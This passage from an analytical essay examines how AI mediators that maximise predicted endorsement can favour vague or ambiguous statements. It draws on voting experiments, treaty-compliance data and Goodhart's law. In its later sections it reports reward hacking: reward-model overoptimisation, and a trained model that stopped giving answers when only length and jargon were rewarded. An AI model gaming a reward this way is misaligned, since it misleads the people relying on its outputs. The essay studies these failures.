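People also fail to notice what their opinions entail. In this they differ from the "ideal" receiver that Carnap and Bar-Hillel imagine when explaining their theory informally, who has a perfect memory and knows all the logical consequences of any set of sentences. For example, a ban on all vehicles except residents' from 8:00 to 9:00 entails that a visiting grandfather may not stop on the lane at 8:40 to let out a child on crutches. This consequence is logically weaker than the ban, because it rules out much less, but someone who signed the ban might well reject it on seeing it written down. A logically weaker statement can therefore be more vivid and less popular than the statement that entails it.

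Many systems also collect more than a yes or no. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) describes how participants in the Habermas Machine's citizens' assembly rated their agreement with each statement on one seven-point scale and its quality on another. A participant might give the closure a 7 because it solves the problem and offers reasons, and give the safety sentence a 5 because it's true but hardly worth saying. Entailment implies only that they accept both. It doesn't determine their ratings or which statement they rank first, and the Habermas Machine selects statements by predicted rankings. Community Notes raters judge whether a note is helpful, and a note can become less helpful by saying less.

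The argument also compares statements one at a time, while tools such as Pol.is can show several with broad support, which together can be much more specific than any one of them. Carnap and Bar-Hillel give an example with 64 possibilities and two sentences, each of which leaves 32 open and so contains one bit of information. Only one possibility is compatible with both sentences, so together they contain six bits. A town could therefore agree on a definite plan by endorsing two fairly general statements. However, fewer people may accept both statements than accept either one. If four out of five residents accept each statement, but a different person rejects each one, only three accept both and are committed to the plan.

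Finally, a compromise need not be a weaker version of anyone's opinion. Suppose the mother insists on a closure, and the father will accept one only with a drop-off bay, the neighbour only with speed bumps, and a grandmother only with a warden. The only plan that satisfies all four people is to take all four measures. A statement of that plan contains four bits and has unanimous support, although none of the four may have thought of it beforehand. Tessler and colleagues note that common ground often involves new syntheses like this, which go beyond combining the initial opinions.

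They are hard to find. According to *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, views with consensus support are rare on divisive issues, and even where one exists, participants might not submit it. A system that only selects from participants' statements would miss the four-part plan if nobody submitted it. A system that writes its own drafts could propose the plan, provided its drafts include such combinations and its reward model correctly predicts that the father will drop his objection once there is a bay.

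## When ambiguous wording gains agreement, and what it costs

Suppose a hundred residents are asked to sign a proposal to close Mill Lane at drop-off time. Fifty drivers will sign only if parents may still stop to let a child out, and fifty walkers will sign only if parents may not. A text that states either rule gets 50 signatures. A facilitator then proposes closing the lane "to through traffic" without defining the phrase, so each resident decides whether to sign based on what they assume it means. If c is the share of residents who assume the reading they favour, the ambiguous text gets 100c signatures, so it beats the precise texts only if c is above one half.

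Ambiguity alone doesn't raise c above one half. If all the residents think the phrase lets parents stop, only the drivers sign. If they settle on a reading at random, half of each camp signs, which again makes 50. To see what a gain requires, let a be the share of drivers who think the text allows stopping, and b the share of walkers who think so. The signers are the drivers who think it does and the walkers who think it doesn't, so

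c = (a + 1 − b) / 2 = 1/2 + (a − b) / 2

The ambiguous text gets more signatures than a clear one only if a is greater than b, meaning that residents who want stopping allowed are more likely than the others to read the text as allowing it. If a is 80% and b is 20%, 80 residents sign, 30 more than would sign a clear text, only because the two camps understand the wording differently. When the engineer puts up a sign that lets parents stop, 40 of the 80 signers discover that they endorsed a policy they oppose. That policy still has 50 supporters, the same number as before the facilitator wrote the text.

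Ambiguous wording wins most easily when the group is evenly split. With 70 drivers and 30 walkers, the drivers' text would get 70 signatures, so an ambiguous text would need c above 0.7 to beat it.

How a system combines the camps' answers also matters. The table compares two scores, the share of all residents who agree and the share who agree in whichever camp agrees less. The Israeli and Palestinian dialogues used the second kind of score.

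| Text | Drivers who agree | Walkers who agree | All residents | Lower camp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents may stop | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Parents may not stop | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| "Through traffic", read at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| "Through traffic", c = 0.8 in each camp | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Under the lowest-camp score, each precise text gets zero because one whole camp rejects it. The ambiguous text wins if even a few people in each camp happen to read it their way, without anyone reading it wishfully. Multiplying the camps' rates gives the same result. For the Community Notes formula, assume equally lenient raters, camps at opposite ends of the axis, a general tendency of 0.3 and no penalties. A precise text then has an intercept of 0.2 and the ambiguous one has c − 0.3, so c must again exceed one half for the ambiguous text to win. A genuine compromise that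 60% of each camp accepted would beat the ambiguous text on all of these scores if people read the ambiguous text at random, but would lose to it if c were 0.8.

Some residents will notice that the phrase is undefined. If a share n of all residents refuse to sign for that reason, and the rest behave as before, the text gets 100c(1 − n) signatures. When c is 0.8, it still gets more signatures than the precise texts if fewer than 37.5% refuse.

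People can find a great deal of personal meaning in text that nobody wrote about them. The psychologist Bertram Forer gave every student in his introductory class the same personality description, taken mostly from a newsstand astrology book. Dickson and Kelly's review *The Barnum Effect in Personality Assessment* reports that the students rated the accuracy of their profiles at 4.3 on average, on a scale from 0 to 5. Only five students gave a rating below 4, and none went below 2.

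For *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, Forer (1949) gave all his students the same personality profile and asked them to rate how well it fitted them. He distinguished descriptions too general to correspond to any behaviour from those that apply to everyone, as having two eyes applies to all vertebrates. The students were right to think that such statements fitted them, but their ratings were no evidence that the profile described them individually. The profile mixed general statements with ambiguous ones, so the ratings don't show how much each kind contributed. They also don't show how much lower a specific profile would have scored, because no student was given one.

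### Why voters might choose a vague candidate

Political scientists have studied a similar problem in elections, where a candidate can promise to "reform" a tax without saying how. Their theories differ on how voters respond to the missing detail.

Shepsle's *The Strategy of Ambiguity* (1972) treats an ambiguous position as a lottery over definite ones. A voter assigns a probability to each thing the candidate might do, then compares this lottery with what the other candidate offers. Whether ambiguity helps the candidate therefore depends on voters' attitudes to risk.

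Suppose one text would close Mill Lane for 30 minutes, and another leaves the length open, with the council equally likely to choose no closure or 60 minutes. A resident who wants 60 minutes gets 30 minutes less than that under the precise text. Under the open text, she gets either the full 60 minutes or no closure. Which text she prefers depends on how her dissatisfaction grows as the closure gets further from 60 minutes.

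| Dissatisfaction grows with | 30-minute text | Open text, on average | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| the square of the distance | 900 | 1,800 | the 30-minute text |
| the distance itself | 30 | 30 | neither |
| the square root of the distance | 5.5 | 3.9 | the open text |

The first row describes a risk-averse person, for whom a large miss is far worse than two small ones. The last describes someone who cares mainly about getting exactly what she wants, so once she misses, missing by more matters little to her. The same figures apply to a resident who wants no closure. A resident whose ideal is 30 minutes always prefers the precise text, because a gamble can only take her further from what she wants. If 60 of the hundred residents were at the two extremes and reacted as in the last row, the open text would win by 60 to 40, even though its average outcome was also 30 minutes.

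In Shepsle's main case, the incumbent has a known position and the challenger can be vague. If most voters like risk over a range of policies that includes the median voter's ideal, the challenger can beat an incumbent at the median by offering a lottery centred on the same point. Jensen (2007) summarises this result in *Projection Effects and Strategic Ambiguity in Electoral Competition* and adds that the challenger may still lack a position that beats everything the incumbent could choose.

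Jensen also describes objections that the political scientist Benjamin Page made in 1976. Page doubted that most voters like risk. He also thought lotteries were a poor model of vague statements, because voters can't easily turn what candidates say into objective probabilities. In his own theory, candidates choose how much to emphasise each issue, and voters give more weight to a candidate's position on an issue the more the candidate emphasises it. Candidates therefore emphasise issues on which people agree and stay vague about issues that divide people, whether or not voters like risk.

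Page's theory applies easily to a group statement. Suppose a text covers both child safety, which every resident values at +1, and a closure, which supporters value at +1 and opponents at −2. If a share w of the text's emphasis is on safety, an opponent's evaluation is w − 2(1 − w), or 3w − 2, which is positive when w exceeds two thirds. A drafter can therefore win over opponents by adding paragraphs about safety while leaving the closure in a subordinate clause. This works even if everyone reads the clause correctly, because opponents give it less weight.

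Jensen's own model is closest to the example of the drivers and walkers. A candidate announces a range of policies, and voters who like the candidate for other reasons think the policies nearest their own ideal are more likely. Voters who dislike the candidate think the policies furthest from their ideal are more likely, and neutral voters treat the whole range as equally likely. Psychologists call this projection. Jensen assumes all voters are averse to risk, so any advantage from ambiguity must come from projection. He finds that a candidate whom nobody dislikes can beat an opponent who takes the median position by being ambiguous, even if only an arbitrarily small group likes him.

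A trusted facilitator may play the same role in a consensus-seeking system as a popular candidate does in an election. If the drivers and the walkers both assume she wouldn't propose something unfair to them, each group has a reason to read "through traffic" in its own favour. An undefined phrase from the council's parking department might win much less agreement.

These explanations also imply different reactions when the engineer announces her reading. A resident who knowingly gambled may be disappointed but can't claim that anyone misled her. A resident who projected will think that the engineer has broken the agreement. A resident who paid attention mainly to the paragraphs on safety may form a view about stopping only then. All three sign the ambiguous text, so you can't tell them apart by counting signatures.

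### An experiment on vague candidates

Real elections are a poor test of these theories because politicians avoid vagueness where it would hurt them, and voters know more about candidates they already like. Tomz and Van Houweling (2009), in *The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity*, avoided both problems by inventing candidates and randomly assigning their positions.

In August 2007, a nationally representative sample of 1,001 American adults placed themselves on a seven-point scale from a large increase in government services to a large decrease. They then chose between a candidate at one point on the scale and a vague one. In the first comparison, the vague candidate said whether services should increase or decrease but not by how much, which left three of the seven points open. Later comparisons used three-point ranges nearer the middle. Half the respondents saw candidates identified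 only by letters, and the other half saw a Democrat and a Republican.

The candidates' distance from the respondent mattered most. When candidates were identified by letters, respondents chose the vague one 4% of the time if the precise one was at least four points closer to them, and 94% of the time if the vague one was at least four points closer, with its position taken as the middle of its range. Cases where the two were equally close are better evidence of the effect of vagueness itself.

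| Type of tie | Chose the vague candidate, letters | Chose the vague candidate, parties |
|---|---|---|
| Precise candidate at the middle of the vague candidate's range | 32% | 50% |
| Candidates equally far from the respondent, on opposite sides | 64% | 62% |
| Average of the two | 48% | 56% |

Tomz and Van Houweling conclude that vagueness doesn't repel voters on average and may attract them. But the top row is especially relevant to someone drafting a group statement, because it compares a position with a blurred version of the same position, like the choice between a precise draft and a softened one. Without party labels, only about a third of respondents chose the blurred version. Tomz and Van Houweling suggest that respondents may have taken the mention of vagueness as a criticism, because it was the only difference between these candidates. Group members who see both drafts side by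 side could react the same way.

The result was different when the alternative was elsewhere on the scale. Respondents later saw some of the same contests with a precise candidate at the middle of the range in place of the vague one. Comparing each person's two choices shows whether vagueness won or lost that vote. With letters, vagueness attracted 39 of the 207 people it could have attracted and drove away 35 of the 275 it could have driven away. The net gain was 4 votes in 482, or 0.8 percentage points, indistinguishable from zero. With party labels, the net gain was 2.1 points.

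When candidates had party labels, most of the gain from vagueness came from members of the candidate's own party. Vagueness raised their support by 5.3 points and made no net difference among members of the other party. When respondents guessed a vague candidate's true position, they placed a candidate from their own party 0.32 of a step closer to themselves than the middle of the range. They placed a candidate from the other party 0.11 of a step further away, which could be due to chance. They showed no clear bias about candidates identified by letters.

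In the terms of the Mill Lane example, people needed a reason to trust the candidate before they leaned toward the favourable reading. Jensen noted that earlier studies following the same voters over time had found no compelling evidence of projection, so the randomly assigned labels provide new evidence. That evidence isn't conclusive, because a party label also carries information about policy. A Democrat who wants far more services may reasonably expect a vague Democratic candidate to want them too.

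Shepsle's theory has some support as well. Among respondents who saw letters, those who preferred to avoid risks were about 9 percentage points less likely to choose the vague candidate. People who were extremely sure of their own position were also about 9 points less likely to do so, although this estimate could just about be due to chance. But neither risk nor optimism can explain choosing a vague candidate when the precise one stands exactly at the voter's ideal and at the middle of the vague range. Among respondents who saw letters, 25% still did. Tomz and Van Houweling calculate that risk and optimism together could explain only about a quarter of the choices of vague candidates in ties centred on the same point. They suggest that some voters value flexibility. Mistakes probably contributed too, but the error rate in their other research was only 15.5%.

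The experiment may not fully apply to group statements, because respondents saw the vague candidate's range marked on a diagram and so knew what the candidate had left open. By the definitions used here, such a position is general, and becomes ambiguous only if people later disagree about what it permits. The residents who sign the sentence about through traffic, however, may not realise that it has another reading. The experiment also tested only ranges of three points, and Tomz and Van Houweling caution that voters might reject a totally vague candidate.

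In an election, an opponent gains by exposing an evasion. Many consensus procedures lack this safeguard. In a 1984 debate among Democratic candidates, Walter Mondale asked Gary Hart "Where's the beef?", and Hart's vagueness became less effective. When a facilitator reads out the sentence about through traffic, nobody in the room has a similar incentive to ask about parents who stop, and members who like their own reading have some reason to keep quiet.

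### What states did with flexible wording

However ambiguity affects the number of signatures, someone eventually has to act on the text. International agreements provide evidence about what happens then, because negotiators often use loose wording to get a deal and governments must then decide how to carry it out.

Many negotiators regard loose wording as second best because they expect it to change behaviour, but much less than firm wording would. That expectation is hard to check because they tend to reserve loose wording for the most difficult commitments. If governments ignore a vague clause, the cause might be the wording or the difficulty of the commitment.

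Linos and Pegram (2016), in *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements*, found an agreement in which this problem was unusually small. The Paris Principles describe how countries should set up national human rights institutions, which are independent bodies that monitor a government's conduct. Delegates met in Paris for three days in 1991, and many governments stayed away because they expected no formal outcome. Representatives of four existing institutions drafted the Principles behind the scenes, and the meeting adopted them without debate. The UN General Assembly endorsed them unchanged two years later. States therefore had little chance to weaken the parts they disliked.

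Linos and Pegram call wording flexible if it is vague, optional or conditional, and firm otherwise. Under a flexible duty to destroy "substantial quantities" of a chemical, a government that destroys 500 tons can argue that it has complied, which it couldn't do under a firm duty to destroy 1,000 tons. They recorded which of 22 safeguards the institutions of 107 countries had when founded. The Principles recommend eight of these safeguards firmly and nine flexibly, and don't mention the other five.

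The firm recommendations don't seem to have been easier to follow. Institutions founded before the meeting already had 63% of the safeguards the meeting later recommended firmly and 64% of those it recommended flexibly. Experts later rated the two groups of safeguards as almost equally difficult to introduce, at 2.54 and 2.53 on a five-point scale, but rated the firmly recommended ones as somewhat more important.

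Among institutions founded after the meeting, a safeguard that the Principles didn't mention had a 55% chance of adoption, holding other factors at their averages. Firm wording raised this to 74%, while flexible wording made no detectable difference compared with leaving the safeguard out. Firm wording made a bigger difference in authoritarian states, where it raised the chance from 42% to 81%, than in democracies, where it raised it from 60% to 73%.

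Flexible wording may even have done harm. The table shows how likely a country's institution was to have the recommended safeguards, by founding date.

| | Before the meeting | After the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Firm wording, democracies | 65% | 76% |
| Firm wording, authoritarian states | 65% | 81% |
| Flexible wording, democracies | 65% | 64% |
| Flexible wording, authoritarian states | 64% | 44% |

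Linos and Pegram suggest that authoritarian governments wanted to look compliant without creating a powerful monitor. Such governments could do this by adopting the safeguards that outsiders could easily check and fewer of the others. This comparison is less reliable than the previous one, because different countries founded institutions in the two periods.

Chile's government used a flexible clause to justify a weaker human rights institution. The institution, created in 2009, could not receive complaints from individuals, a standard power in Latin America. A minister defended the omission by saying that the Paris Principles did not make the power indispensable. The UN human rights representative for the region objected that Chile's would be the only such institution in Latin America without it. Supporters of a stronger institution could have resisted more effectively if the clause had been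 firm, and perhaps also if the minister had been unable to cite the Principles.

A statement about Mill Lane could have a similar effect if its signatories ask the council to build a drop-off bay by September and to take "appropriate measures" against through traffic. A council with little money has a reason to spend it on the bay, which residents can see, and can then claim to have followed the statement. The walkers signed because of the phrase about through traffic, but they cannot use it to show that the council has failed. In an article for general readers, Linos and Pegram warn of the same risk in climate policy, where states may concentrate on firm commitments to limit warming and neglect flexibly worded ones on adapting to it.

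The study doesn't isolate the effect of ambiguity, because the Principles mostly signal a weak recommendation with the word "may". Many of the flexible clauses were therefore optional, and a government could ignore them without misreading anything. Linos and Pegram also doubt that their finding about flexible wording would necessarily hold for agreements that states had negotiated themselves. A government that argued for a vague clause might feel more bound by it than one that had no part in drafting it.

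Firm wording can also discourage countries from acting. Linos and Pegram examined a dozen countries that might have been expected to have an institution but did not. In most, civil war, dictatorship or isolation would probably have prevented one under any wording. But they found tentative evidence that Pakistan, Iran and China might have acted sooner if the firm recommendations had been more flexible.

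### When leaving a question open helps

People often need to act together before they agree on everything, and demanding complete precision could prevent them from acting at all. The consequences depend heavily on which part of the agreement they leave open.

One option is to leave out the reasons. A mother may support closing Mill Lane because of collisions, a neighbour because of exhaust fumes and a shopkeeper because she hopes for more customers on foot. They can all sign a text that gives the hours and exemptions without giving reasons. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on what to do but not on the principles behind it. The engineer can implement this text as easily as one with a justification, so it meets the goal of a shared position definite enough to act on. An automated mediator that scored statements by how much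 they explained would be wrong to mark it down.

Leaving out the reasons causes a problem when the text doesn't cover a new case. If a delivery firm asked whether its electric vans could use the lane, the mother would object and the neighbour would not. They would have to negotiate again, but the closure would have operated in the meantime, and each of them understood what she had signed.

Another option is to leave part of the action open. Diplomats use the term constructive ambiguity for wording deliberately left open so that each side can accept it. *Comma but Differentiated Responsibilities* (Biniaz, 2016), a compendium by a US State Department lawyer, covers punctuation and 30 other ways climate negotiators have resolved issues. Its title plays on "common but differentiated responsibilities", a phrase in climate agreements that assigns a shared burden without specifying how to divide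 it.

Constructive ambiguity is easiest to defend when the negotiators know what they have left undecided. Two governments might cooperate on monitoring emissions while they continue to argue about who should pay for cuts. They could say openly that they disagree about payment, but each may need to tell its voters that it conceded nothing. An ambiguous phrase lets both sign and start monitoring without deceiving each other, though it may still mislead the voters.

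Residents who sign a statement about Mill Lane are in a different position, because they are both the negotiators and the public. If an automated mediator chose "through traffic" for its high predicted endorsement, nobody may know that the phrase conceals a dispute. A reward model trained on people's ratings could learn that both drivers and walkers tend to like the phrase without representing why. The statement would then be worded like constructive ambiguity but lack the mutual understanding that justifies it.

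Deferring the dispute helps if the residents can do something useful in the meantime. They might build the bay and appoint a warden now, since both camps want these whether or not parents may stop on the lane. Deferring also helps if the delay is likely to change what either camp needs or believes. After a term with the bay open, the drivers might find that they no longer need to stop on the lane, or the walkers might see that few cars do. A dispute about values that no trial could affect will probably be just as hard to settle in the spring, and by then one camp may have built its plans around its own reading of the wording.

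Someone must also be able to settle the question later, under a rule that both camps accept. Otherwise, whoever carries out the text will settle it. The Paris Principles left much to national governments. This seems to have done little harm in democracies, where safeguards recommended in flexible terms were about as common after the meeting as before. Those safeguards became less common in authoritarian states, whose governments had the most to lose from a strong monitor. An open clause is therefore riskier when whoever interprets it benefits from a weak reading.

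The facilitator can defer the question without ambiguous wording. She could write: "The town should close Mill Lane from 8:00 to 9:00 to drivers who cross it without stopping. The council will decide by 1 March whether parents may stop." Everyone would read this the same way, and the engineer would know what to enforce in the meantime. Some residents might refuse to sign, because they could no longer assume the text gave them what they wanted. Their refusals would show how many of the earlier signatures depended on the misunderstanding.

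If the facilitator keeps the original phrase, she can still ask each signer what the text leaves undecided. If drivers and walkers both say it doesn't settle whether parents may stop, they have agreed to postpone the issue. If the drivers say it obviously lets parents stop and the walkers say it obviously doesn't, the signatures hide a disagreement that will probably come out the first morning a warden sends a car away.

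## What stronger selection and training do

A mediator that writes a thousand drafts about Mill Lane instead of two, and keeps the one with the highest predicted endorsement, has more chances to find a compromise the residents really like. It also has more chances to find a sentence that scores well for some other reason. Training goes further because it changes what the model writes in the first place.

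### Four ways for endorsement to mislead

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial versions of the law. These versions often occur together, but each has a different cause.

The regressional version comes from noise. If a reward model scores 16 drafts with random errors, the winner probably has a large positive error, so residents will like it less than predicted. If the drafts' true quality and the errors are normally distributed with the same variance, a draft that scores two points above average is, on average, one point better than average. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems about artificial agents, says this version seems the easiest to beat, since a Bayesian can discount high scores. But halving each score's distance from the average corrects the forecast without changing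 which draft wins.

In the extremal version of Goodhart's law, very high scores come from unusual texts. Among ordinary drafts, one that 75% of residents would sign may well be more useful than one that 55% would sign, because it also accommodates the florist's deliveries. Near 100%, drafts with more support could be less useful, if the only sentences everyone will sign are ones like "The town should make Mill Lane safer for children". Testing the mediator only on ordinary drafts would not reveal this.

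The causal version arises when a system produces a sign of agreement without whatever usually causes that sign. Suppose that in past negotiations, texts containing "recognising the needs of parents who drive" won more signatures because facilitators added the phrase after finding those parents somewhere to stop their cars. A model that learned this association might put the phrase in every draft, and could gain signatures even though nobody had found the parents a place to stop.

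In the adversarial version, someone with other aims exploits the selection rule. A council official who would rather spend nothing on Mill Lane knows that the system picks the most widely endorsed text. He submits "The council should take appropriate measures", which wins, and he then puts up a poster as the appropriate measure.

Selecting from more drafts by the same model can worsen the regressional and extremal problems, since these require only selection. The causal problem requires a system that changes the text, as training does. The adversarial problem requires people who know how the system selects drafts.

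### Choosing the best of n drafts

The forerunner of the Habermas Machine used best-of-n selection with 16 candidates. To measure how strongly this kind of selection acts, researchers compare the texts that win with those the model would write if nobody selected. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It takes the factor by which selection makes each text more likely, and averages the logarithm of that factor over the winning texts. For best-of-n selection it is

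KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The formula follows from ranks. Let u be the chance that a random draft scores below a given text. Without selection, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A text wins only if the other n − 1 candidates score lower, so selection multiplies its probability by n·uⁿ⁻¹. The logarithm of this factor is ln n + (n − 1) ln u, and the average of ln u among winners is −1/n. (This assumes that no two texts have exactly the same score.)

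The divergence is 1.84 nats at n = 16 and 2.50 at n = 32, where a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms. Doubling the number of drafts never adds more than 0.69 nats, and reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 drafts. The formula doesn't depend on what the score measures, so selection with a divergence of 1.84 nats could favour a good compromise or a platitude.

Even this mild pressure can matter if a bad text has the highest score and turns up occasionally. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives a numerical example with three possible outputs. The version below uses Gans's figures with labels from Mill Lane. "Worth" is how well a statement serves as a shared position people can act on, and the score is 60% worth and 40% inoffensiveness.

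| Draft | Chance of being written | Worth | Inoffensiveness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the lane, exempt deliveries and open a drop-off bay | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Restrict cars at drop-off time | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Make Mill Lane safer for children | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The safety sentence is selected whenever it is among the n candidates, which happens with probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ. Checking the score on a random sample of drafts would still be reassuring, because the score's correlation with worth is 0.88.

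| Candidates (n) | Safety sentence wins | Average score of winner | Average worth of winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.626 | 0.762 |
| 32 | 48% | 0.630 | 0.662 |
| 128 | 92% | 0.638 | 0.438 |

Going from one draft to four helps because the closure is then very likely to be among them. Beyond four, extra drafts mostly add chances for the safety sentence to appear. With 19 or more drafts, the winner is worth less on average than a single unselected draft, even though its average score is still rising.

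Gans models training in this example by multiplying each output's original probability by exp(score/λ), so a smaller λ means stronger optimisation. The safety sentence becomes the most common output when λ falls below about 0.006, and almost the only one as λ approaches zero.

The result depends on a narrow margin. If the safety sentence's inoffensiveness were 0.9 instead of 1.0, its score would be 0.60, below the closure's 0.62, and more candidates would always help. More candidates eventually do harm if any empty text outscores the best definite one, even slightly. The harm would appear with far fewer candidates if the model wrote the safety sentence in a fifth of its drafts instead of 2%, because a set of 16 would then include it 97% of the time.

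### Reward-model overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found a similar rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, an influential study of how far a language model can be optimised against a reward model before the true quality of its answers declines. Because collecting enough human ratings would have been expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for people. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its preferences between pairs of answers. Then they optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked its scores from both the proxy and the 6-billion-parameter model.

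The proxy's score kept climbing, while the stand-in's score rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the stand-in's score R closely followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n selection

R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts a model to make highly scored outputs more likely

Here α reflects how much optimisation helps at first, and β how quickly the proxy's errors cancel the benefit. Under the best-of-n formula, the benefit peaks at d = α/(2β). Larger proxies and more training data gave better results, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but peaked at almost the same divergence.

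These figures come from models of the GPT-3 generation, so a designer today can't use them to decide how many drafts are too many. The experiment also leaves out part of the problem with group statements, which is that people may approve of a statement too vague to act on. It used a model of people's preferences in place of people, so the decline in Gao and colleagues' curve measured only the gap between predicted and real approval.

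Later theory helps explain the fall. Gao and colleagues pointed out that independent, normally distributed noise couldn't have caused it, since under that assumption the true score always rises with the proxy. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* shows that normally distributed errors produce only a weak form of the law. The law becomes strong if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that huge errors are more common than huge successes. A higher score then goes with a worse result among the highest-scoring options. This result applies more naturally to a reward model's raw scores, which have no fixed ceiling, than to an agreement rate, which can't exceed 100%. But errors needn't be huge to do harm, as the three-output example shows with scores that all lie between 0 and 1.

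Maier and colleagues conclude from this kind of theory that developers can't know in advance where further optimisation becomes harmful, and they argue for a principled limit on how strongly developers optimise general-purpose AI. Gao and colleagues' experiment partly counts against the claim about prediction. They chose their best-of-n formula using data from up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. However, they could fit the curve only because the stand-in gave them the true score at each step, and the designers of a mediator have no such score for definiteness.

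### When a definite answer earns nothing

Best-of-n selection can only choose among drafts the model already writes, but reinforcement learning can turn a platitude that used to appear in 2% of drafts into the usual output.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied what happens when an objective leaves out some things people care about. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) describes them as formalising the intuition that such an omission can be catastrophic once a system uses its resources optimally. Neth's argument about untracked features is similar, because in both cases a resource connects what the objective includes with what it leaves out.

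For a group statement, the resource could be length. Suppose a mediator may use 60 words, and its draft uses 35 of them for hours, exemptions and the drop-off bay, and 25 for reassurance. If each reassuring word adds a little predicted endorsement and each practical word adds none, the 60 words with the highest predicted endorsement are all reassurance. A mediator that stopped optimising early might still have 20 practical words. If some details won signatures, only those details would be safe from cutting. The father signs only if the text promises a bay, so those words would survive, while the hours of the closure might disappear.

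In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) report an unusual case in which a model's responses literally ran out of room for the answer, which was not rewarded. They trained Qwen3-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters, on yes-or-no legal questions. The reward depended on citations, legal jargon and length, not on whether the model answered correctly or at all. They instructed the model to end with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No", and each response could contain at most 256 tokens (words or word fragments). They then tested the model on 320 new questions.

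| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 107 words | 193 words |
| Gave an answer in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Correct, when it gave an answer | 55.6% | 65.7% |

The last figure is based on only about 35 answers, too few to rule out guessing. On a smaller set of questions, accuracy fell among the questions that were answered.

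Sahoo and Shenk call this strategic abstention. They argue formally that never answering is an optimal strategy when the reward depends only on surface features and an answer doesn't improve them. Their training records also support another explanation. The responses grew until they reached the 256-token limit, which may have cut off answers the model was going to give. Testing the trained model with a higher limit would help separate these explanations, but Sahoo and Shenk leave that for later work. They also trained only one model, in a single run.

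On either explanation, training rewarded length but not giving an answer, and most of the answers disappeared. Anyone who trains a mediator without rewarding definiteness could get the same result. It isn't evidence that approval makes writing vague, because the reward included no human approval, real or predicted. A missing answer is also easier to notice than a vague one. An automated check can find a response with no "Yes" or "No", but the safety sentence would pass any check of its form because it is a complete recommendation.

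### Learning from Community Notes ratings

A more direct test would train a model on ratings from people who disagree with one another. Li and colleagues propose doing this on Community Notes and call the method "reinforcement learning from community feedback". A reward model would predict how different types of rater would judge a draft note, and the note intercept calculated from these simulated ratings would be the writer's reward. Conventional training on human feedback often uses simple comparisons from a small group of people, which contain less information about where camps disagree.

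Li and colleagues predict that maximising this reward alone would lead to a "safe, bland optimum", but they report no experiment that tests this. They also describe blandness mainly as a matter of style, fearing that AI-written notes will converge on one "optimally inoffensive" manner and crowd out more expressive human writers. A bland style overlaps with generality but isn't the same thing. Notes could all share a flat tone and still each give the date and source of a photograph, while a lively note might contain nothing that anyone could check.

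X began accepting notes from AI writers in late 2025, but people still did all the rating. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its notes with human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* covers seven months of public data on all AI and human notes, including those from 24 active AI accounts.

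| | Li and Bakker: AI | Li and Bakker: human | R Street: AI | R Street: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | 1,614 | 1,332 | 31,464 | 392,451 |
| Shown publicly | 13.1% | 18.0% | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Typical length | 35.8 words | 26.9 words | 363 characters | 245 characters |
| Sources per note | 1.5 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 1.4 |

Li and Bakker's sample and R Street Institute's comparison give opposite results on whether AI or human notes are shown publicly more often. In Li and Bakker's sample, the AI notes tended to arrive later, because X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it. The median AI note got 22 ratings and the median human note 51, and the scoring formula pulls the scores of notes with few ratings toward zero. R Street Institute compared notes on different posts, so its AI accounts may have written about easier ones. Human notes were shown publicly at twice the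 rate in Li and Bakker's sample as in the whole programme, which suggests that the choice of posts matters a lot.

Li and Bakker tried to correct for the differences in timing. On a scale from 0 to 1, politically central raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human ones. This advantage shrank toward both political extremes, and faster on the right. When Li and Bakker recalculated scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. People who rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post rated them equally 71% of the time, and preferred the AI note in 54% of the remaining cases.

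Neither evaluation's main results include a measure of specificity, such as a count of the possibilities a note rules out or raters' answers about what would make it false. The nearest evidence comes from the reasons that raters could tick. In Li and Bakker's comparison, raters ticked that the note addressed the post's claim in 69.0% of favourable ratings of AI notes and 68.3% of those of human notes. They ticked that key points were missing in 38.4% of critical ratings of AI notes and 39.0% of those of human notes. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero. R Street Institute found that AI notes were 6.4 percentage points more likely to get credit for addressing the claim directly.

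Together with the extra length and sources, this is evidence against the simplest version of the worry, that AI writers win approval by saying almost nothing. Subtler losses are still possible. A note can get longer without adding content, for instance by mentioning that experts have expressed a range of views, and a rater who sees that it is about the right claim may not notice how vague it is. The most common complaint about AI notes in R Street Institute's data was that they weren't needed, which accounted for 50.6% of unhelpful ratings, compared with 42.4% for human notes. Some of these notes were accurate and quite specific but pointless, because they corrected jokes.

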